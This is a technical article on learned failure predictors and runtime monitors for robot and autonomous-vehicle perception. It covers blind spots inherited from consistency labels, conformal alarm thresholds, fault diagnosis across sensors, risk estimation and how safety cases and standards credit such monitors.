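| Normal | fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The later network drove more safely on its own, but the monitor prevented a smaller share of its crashes. In heavier traffic, the network alone caused 26 percent fewer crashes than the earlier version, yet the car with the monitor crashed 18 percent more often. A team that assumed the monitor was still as effective as before would have underestimated the new crash rate by 39 percent, averaged over all traffic conditions.

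The simulated car drove very poorly, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result only as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common. But the mechanism also applies to failure predictors.

Suppose a component makes 800 errors of a kind that the checker catches 90 percent of the time, and 200 of a kind that it catches 10 percent of the time. The checker catches 740 of the 1,000 errors and misses 260. Retraining then reduces errors of the first kind from 800 to 200 and doesn't change the number of the second kind. The checker now catches only half of the errors, but the number it misses falls from 260 to 200, so the robot is safer. The robot becomes less safe only if retraining also adds errors of the second kind. If there were 280 of them instead of 200, the checker would miss 272 errors, compared with 260 before retraining. Something similar must have happened in the simulated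 heavy traffic, where crashes that the monitor couldn't prevent became more frequent.

Consistency labels could make this shift more likely. If a team retrains the component on the disagreements its check finds, the component improves mainly on errors the check can detect. The remaining errors are increasingly ones the check can't detect, and the failure predictor won't learn to recognise them from the same check's labels.

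A failure predictor can also become out of date when the component it describes is replaced. In the 2019 comparison of two stereo algorithms, only one missed a blank wall. If a team had switched to that algorithm but kept the other one's predictor, the robot would have had no warning about the wall. The opposite switch would have produced needless warnings.

Rabiee and Biswas expect fine-tuning to be enough after a small update. Han and Zhang's results partly support this, since a predictor trained on one classifier's errors also worked on another classifier. However, average transfer results can hide a new weakness, because an update that improves depth estimates on most surfaces but worsens them on wet metal would hardly change the average.

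The team can retrain the predictor without new driving if the robot has stored its raw sensor data. They can run the new component on the old recordings and compare its output with the reference again to get new labels. They should use recordings that the new component did not train on. The old labels are of little use because they record where the previous component failed.

### Choices that reduce shared error

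The evidence is strongest for labels from a different type of sensor, such as the Kinect's puddle labels, but whether a particular sensor helps depends on what physically causes the error.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that using different sensors makes physical failures less likely to coincide, but designers may still make related mistakes in the software that interprets the data. For instance, if a camera-based mapping program and a lidar-based one both assume that nothing around them moves, a passing bus could mislead both.

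When no better sensor is available, a slow offline method such as a neural radiance field can use the same images to correct errors caused by the live component's limited computing time, but it cannot supply information that the images lack.

Using a different network design has a smaller effect. On the larger of the two leaderboards, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. For two models of average accuracy, choosing a different developer and architecture would lower this agreement from about 54 to 40 percent, which is still three times the chance level. The developer figure is also the closest thing here to evidence about pretraining, since models from one company probably share much of their training data.

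How well a predictor works also matters more than how much it differs from the component. Littlewood and colleagues show that two programs written by very different methods can be less reliable as a pair than two written by the better method, if the other method produces much worse programs. Han and Zhang found that failure predictors based on transformers, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image, worked best across the two classifier designs they monitored, one of which was also a transformer. A team should therefore choose the predictor that misses the fewest real errors, even if its design resembles the component's.

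The rationale for wide viewpoint changes is good, but the evidence is only indirect. Mostegel and colleagues did not compare different angles in their audit, and Rajule and colleagues tested wider spacing only on the same runs where they had discovered its benefit.

Littlewood and colleagues describe a software experiment in which Ammann and Knight took inputs that made a program fail, changed them slightly and tried again. The chance of another failure ranged from 0 to 99 percent, depending on the fault. Similarly, a new viewpoint could help with moving highlights but not with flat mirrors.

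### The missing experiment

The evidence so far does not directly show whether a learned checker misses the same errors as the consistency check that labelled its training data. *IV-SLAM* compared its predictions with true errors in simulation, and Poggi and colleagues showed that networks can rank pixels better than the checks that supplied their training labels. Neither result separates the errors that the consistency check caught from those it missed.

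A decisive experiment would make that separation. The team would train a failure predictor on consistency labels as usual, then collect test scenes in which it knows the truth without relying on the component or the reference sensor. For glass, it could use the plane-fitting method of Zheng and colleagues. It would find the component's real errors, run the consistency check on each one and report two miss rates for the predictor, one for errors that the check caught and one for errors that it missed. The overall miss rate is

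M = c·m₁ + (1 − c)·m₂

where c is the share of real errors that the check caught, m₁ is the predictor's miss rate on those errors and m₂ is its miss rate on the rest.

Suppose the team finds 200 errors, each on a different object, and the check caught 100 of them. At its chosen threshold, the predictor gives false alarms on 5 percent of correct patches. If the predictor misses 15 of the errors that the check caught and 95 of the errors that the check missed, a test based on consistency labels would give a miss rate of 15 percent, while the true rate is 55 percent. The predictor would warn about only 5 percent of the uncaught errors, the same rate as for correct patches, so it would have inherited the check's blind spot completely. If it missed only 25 of the uncaught errors, it would have learned to recognise most of them from their resemblance to caught ones.

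The team should also train an identical predictor on true labels for the same images. If it misses only 20 of the 100 errors that the consistency check didn't catch, the images contain enough information and the problem is the consistency labels. If it misses 90, better labels alone will not help, and the predictor may need another input or more varied training data. Errors that the check didn't catch may simply be harder to recognise, and without this comparison that difficulty could be mistaken for a problem with the labels.

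The test set can be small. With 100 uncaught errors, a measured miss rate of 50 percent would be uncertain by about plus or minus 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 25 from 95 percent. However, the errors must come from different objects, because a thousand pixels on one glass door provide little information about other doors.

A first version of this test would be easier to run in a simulator. A team could alter the exact depth camera on Rabiee and Biswas's simulated car so that it measures the distance to whatever is behind glass instead of to the glass. They could then train one predictor on labels from the altered readings and another on labels from the exact distances, and test both on the same scenes. The predictors would differ only in whether their training labels had this blind spot. The team could also retrain the perception component and repeat the test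 to measure how much the old predictors' miss rates changed, and whether fine-tuning the predictors restored them.

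## What the predictor can contribute to a safety case

Until someone runs that experiment, a team that puts a failure predictor on a robot has to decide how much to rely on it. For a driverless vehicle, this decision belongs in the *safety case*. The International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a given use in a given environment.

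Part of the argument can be a mathematical proof. Suppose a robot drives at 1 metre per second, needs 0.5 metres to stop, and starts braking when the nearest obstacle seems to be 1 metre away. It will never hit a stationary obstacle as long as its depth estimates are never more than 0.5 metres too long. If the stereo system places a glass door 2 metres too far away, that condition is false, and the robot hits the door even though the proof is correct.

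Proving that the condition itself holds, for example that every depth estimate is within 0.5 metres of the true depth, is much harder. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, report that formal methods have worked for planning and control but are difficult to apply to perception, because someone would have to model the physical world. A *runtime monitor* is software that tries to detect, while the robot is operating, that such a condition no longer holds. A failure predictor could serve as a runtime monitor, but it can't prove that any particular depth estimate is accurate to within 0.5 metres. It can at most support a claim about many estimates, for example that at least 95 percent of errors above 0.5 metres trigger an alarm.

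### Setting an alarm threshold with a guaranteed miss rate

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, show how to get such a guarantee from a few dozen examples. Applied to a failure predictor, the procedure is:

1. Collect n failures that played no part in training, each from a different scene.
2. Run the predictor on them and sort its scores from lowest to highest.
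3. Choose the largest acceptable share of missed failures, a, and find the largest whole number k for which k/(n + 1) is no more than a.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a new input scores at least that much.

With 39 failures and a = 0.05, k is 2. A new failure's score can fall in 40 positions relative to the 39 existing scores: below the lowest, between the lowest and the second lowest, and so on. If the new failure resembles the old ones, all 40 positions are equally likely. Two of them are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 2/40, or 5 percent. Luo and colleagues give a slightly looser general bound of a + 1/(n + 1), which allows for rounding.

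The new failure must resemble the calibration failures in the sense of being exchangeable with them, meaning that reordering the whole set does not change its probability. A new building or a retrained component can violate this condition. The team must then recalibrate, which takes only a small new set of failures. The team may deliberately seek out failures, because the method does not use the proportion of failures to successes, but the mixture of failures must match the one that occurs in use.

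With n failures, the method can guarantee a miss rate no lower than 1/(n + 1), so a 5 percent limit requires at least 19 failures. Luo and colleagues found that about 30 failures work well in practice. They also proved that any method that only ranks scores must raise many false alarms when there are too few failures. With 9 failures and a 5 percent limit, for example, at least half of all safe cases would trigger an alarm.

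In a test on grasping by a robot arm, a 5 percent miss-rate limit produced a 5 percent miss rate and false alarms on 11 percent of successful grasps. Raising the limit to 10 percent reduced false alarms to 4 percent. Luo and colleagues then replaced the grasping network's score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but 90 to 95 percent of successful grasps triggered an alarm. The guarantee therefore does not show that a predictor has learned anything, and it means little without the false-alarm rate. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) kept the same guarantee and reduced false alarms on a simulated quadcopter by using safe flights as well as 25 unsafe ones to set up the warning system.

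The guaranteed 5 percent is also an average, so the miss rate for any one threshold may be higher. With 39 calibration failures, there is about a 9 percent chance that the miss rate exceeds 10 percent. A team that wants more certainty could fix the threshold and then test it on 59 new, independent failures. If the predictor misses none, the team can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below 5 percent.

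Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that clustering matters little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but matters more to a company with a large fleet, because one foggy morning could cause misses in many of its cars.

For blind spots, the most important limitation is that the guarantee averages over all kinds of failure. If 4 percent of failures involve glass and the predictor misses every one of them, it can still meet the 5 percent limit by missing only 1 percent of the rest. Luo and colleagues leave guarantees for particular conditions, such as rain, to future work. One could calibrate a threshold for each kind of surface and use the lowest everywhere, so the robot would not have to recognise the surface. This would need at least 19 failures on each kind of surface and would cause more false alarms.

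### Missed disagreements and missed errors

If the calibration failures come from consistency labels, the guarantee covers disagreements between the component and the reference instead of errors. Suppose every disagreement is a real error, and let S be the share of all errors that the check catches, which is the label sensitivity averaged over errors. At least 1 − a of the caught errors trigger an alarm, but there is no guarantee for the others. The guaranteed recall, meaning the share of all errors that trigger an alarm, is therefore

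S(1 − a)

With S = 0.6 and a = 0.05, the guaranteed recall is 0.57, not 0.95. The true recall may be higher. If the predictor misses exactly 5 percent of the errors that the check caught, its recall lies between 0.57, if it detects none of the errors that the check missed, and 0.97, if it detects all of them. More consistency labels would allow a smaller a, but they cannot raise the guarantee above 0.6.

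False alarms in the labels weaken the guarantee much less. If only a share v of the disagreements are real errors, in the worst case all the missed disagreements are real, and the guarantee becomes S(1 − a/v). With v = 0.9, it falls from 0.570 to 0.567.

Estimating S requires independently confirmed errors, but a team with a few dozen of them can calibrate the threshold on them directly, without estimating S. This suggests training on consistency labels, since quantity matters most in training, and calibrating on independently confirmed errors. The confirmed errors must include some on difficult surfaces such as clear glass, so lidar should not be their only source.

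### Finding out which module is wrong

A consistency check between a camera and a lidar can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. Antonante and colleagues combine the results of many checks to identify which one is at fault. They call a set of checks *κ-diagnosable* if all the faults can be correctly identified from any possible combination of results, as long as there are no more than κ faults.

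In a small example based on theirs, a camera and a lidar each detect obstacles, and a fusion module combines the two lists. One check compares the lidar with the camera, and another compares the camera with the fused list. We assume that a check fails whenever at least one of the lists it compares is wrong, and that the fused list can be right even if one of its inputs is wrong.

| Faulty modules | Lidar and camera | Camera and fusion |
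|---|---|---|
| none | pass | pass |
| lidar | fail | pass |
| fusion | pass | fail |
| camera | fail | fail |
| lidar and fusion | fail | fail |

With at most one faulty module, the results always identify it. With two, they may not, because the last two rows are the same.

Antonante and colleagues applied this analysis to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They compared the obstacles from its camera, lidar, radar and fusion modules in 18 checks, which looked for missed or phantom obstacles, wrong positions and wrong classes. The result depends heavily on how reliable the checks are:

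- If a check fails whenever anything it compares is wrong, κ is 5.
- If it can also pass when both lists are wrong, κ is 3.
- If it can pass when only one list is wrong, κ is 0.

These numbers count a fault in a module and the resulting fault in its output separately, so two faulty detectors make at least four faults, which is more than the middle case allows. Suppose the camera and lidar both miss a pedestrian whom the radar and the fused list include. The camera and lidar lists match, the radar and fused lists match, and all other comparisons fail. A phantom pedestrian in both the radar and fused lists would give the same results. If all four lists omit the pedestrian, every check passes.

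A failure predictor could identify the camera's failure when the camera and lidar miss the same pedestrian, because it judges the camera on its own. The framework allows checks on a single module, such as out-of-distribution detectors. But the predictor's training labels should not come from the lidar, since it missed the pedestrian too.

Antonante and colleagues also compared several ways of inferring faults from the checks, using simulated traffic scenes that included a hidden pedestrian and an overturned truck. The deterministic method finds the smallest set of faults that explains the failed checks. The probabilistic method learns how often each check misses a fault or gives a false alarm, then looks for the most likely set of faults. The learned method is a neural network that takes the connections between checks and faults as input. The baselines were two simple rules. One marks every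 module in a failed check as faulty, and the other marks whichever sensor the designers consider less reliable.

| Method | Accuracy in identifying faults | Accuracy in detecting that there is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Learned (best of four networks at identification) | 92.8% | 76.7% |
| Deterministic | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame the less reliable sensor | 92.4% | 89.1% |
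| Blame every module in a failed check | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The probabilistic method identified faults best, but it was worse at detecting that anything was wrong, because it sometimes classified a failed check as a false alarm. Its recall was only 67 percent. The accuracy figures are high mainly because most of the possible faults are absent at any given moment. With only 165 moments in the test set, differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The simplest rule may be enough for an emergency stop, while identifying the fault is more useful for deciding which module to trust or repair. The probabilistic and learned methods trained on the simulator's exact record of every fault, which a real robot would not have.

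In another simulation, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and this disagreement triggered an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar also missed it, so no sensor detected the deer and the alarm stopped for a few metres.

### Deciding whether a failure matters

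*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer et al., 2023) estimates how much danger a detected failure adds to a car's planned motion, so that the car does not have to stop for every failure. The method calculates this danger from predictions of how traffic will move, whereas the competence-aware planner learned from failed tasks which failures matter.

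When a monitor detects a failure, the software constructs alternative scenes that could explain it. For instance, if the radar detects an obstacle that the camera missed, the alternative scenes contain the obstacle. The software then predicts how the traffic could develop in the original scene and in the alternatives, and gives each possible future a cost, such as one that rises as the time to a collision gets shorter. If A is the cost in the original scene and B the cost in an alternative, the *relative scenario risk* is

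P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

The risk is the probability that the alternative scene is dangerous, given that the original looks safe. The cost limit θ is set so that most futures of the original scene fall below it. Suppose the software samples 1,000 pairs of futures. The original scene's cost stays within the limit in 950 pairs, and the alternative's cost exceeds it in 380 of those 950, so the risk is 380/950, or 0.40. If the missed car is on the other side of a divided road, the two costs are almost equal and the risk is close to zero. The costs are related because most of the scene is the same, so the method uses a copula, a statistical model of how two quantities vary together.

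On 100 failure scenarios built with the nuPlan driving dataset, the method's F1 score was twice that of the best earlier method. The method assumes that at least one module perceived the scene correctly. If every sensor misses a glass barrier, no alternative scene will contain the barrier, and the estimated risk will stay low. A failure predictor that reads only the image can warn that the camera is probably wrong, but it can't indicate what is really there, so the software would have to consider many possible obstacles, which could bring back the needless stops.

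### What the standards ask for

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, document a safety case, and monitor vehicles after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

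A proposed amendment from June 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, calls for a description of how the system responds to failures, including fallback operation, redundancy and diversity of systems. Perception errors seem to count as failures. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, in draft guidance the phrase "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities" covers any failure in the system's ability to drive under its intended conditions, including faults inside the system itself.

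ISO's standards separate broken equipment from equipment that works as designed but not well enough. ISO 26262 covers electronic faults, while ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) addresses systems that rely on sensors and can behave dangerously without such a fault, as a stereo system does in front of glass. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024) extends this to AI, including dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs. It concentrates on machine learning and describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety claim.

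The scope statements and summaries of these documents set no maximum miss rate for a learned monitor, so the manufacturer has to justify one in the safety case. ISO 26262 has the clearest principle on independence. It allows a manufacturer to divide a safety requirement between two redundant elements, each built to a less demanding level, only if the two are sufficiently independent. Running a failure predictor on its own computer would protect it from the component's crashes, but would not make it independent if its labels came from a reference that fails on the same surfaces as the component.

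### Extra protection or measured credit

A safety case can give the predictor no *safety credit*, which means the vehicle must be safe enough even if the predictor never raises an alarm. Any accidents the predictor prevents are then additional to the required safety. Alternatively, the safety case can give the predictor measured credit by counting a share of the component's failures as handled.

The argument for giving the predictor no credit is that its recall is least certain for the failures that matter most. Consistency labels do not reveal S, an average can hide a complete failure on glass, and each software update can invalidate the calibration. A team that credits the predictor with catching most errors may also accept a worse component or a higher speed. Even without credit, the predictor needs evidence that it does no harm, because sudden braking after a false alarm can cause a collision.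 The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes a related allowance for automated parking by letting a car continue its trip if it only appears to have left its permitted area because of a brief positioning error.

Supporters of crediting the predictor's measured benefit can reply that safety cases already rely on statistical evidence for other parts, and that ignoring this benefit could rule out a safer vehicle. A team that gets no credit for the predictor also has less reason to measure how well it works. Luo and colleagues similarly argue that the limited guarantee from conformal calibration is better than none.

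The credit a safety case can reasonably give the predictor depends on where the calibration data came from. Suppose a component exceeds its error limit 100 times a year. A team that applies the 95 percent from consistency labels to all failures would expect 5 failures without an alarm, but with S = 0.6 the guarantee allows 43. If the robot also responds in time to only 90 percent of the alarms, the number of failures that could lead to danger rises to 49.

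Independently confirmed errors would justify more credit, as long as the team gives it separately for each kind of failure. If 90 of the 100 failures come from glare and reflections, and the team has calibrated the predictor on confirmed errors of both kinds, the team can expect at most 4.5 of those 90 to pass without an alarm. If the other 10 involve glass and nobody has tested the predictor on glass, they should get no credit, which raises the maximum expected number of missed failures to 14.5. When the component changes, this credit should lapse until the team recalibrates the predictor on the new component's errors.
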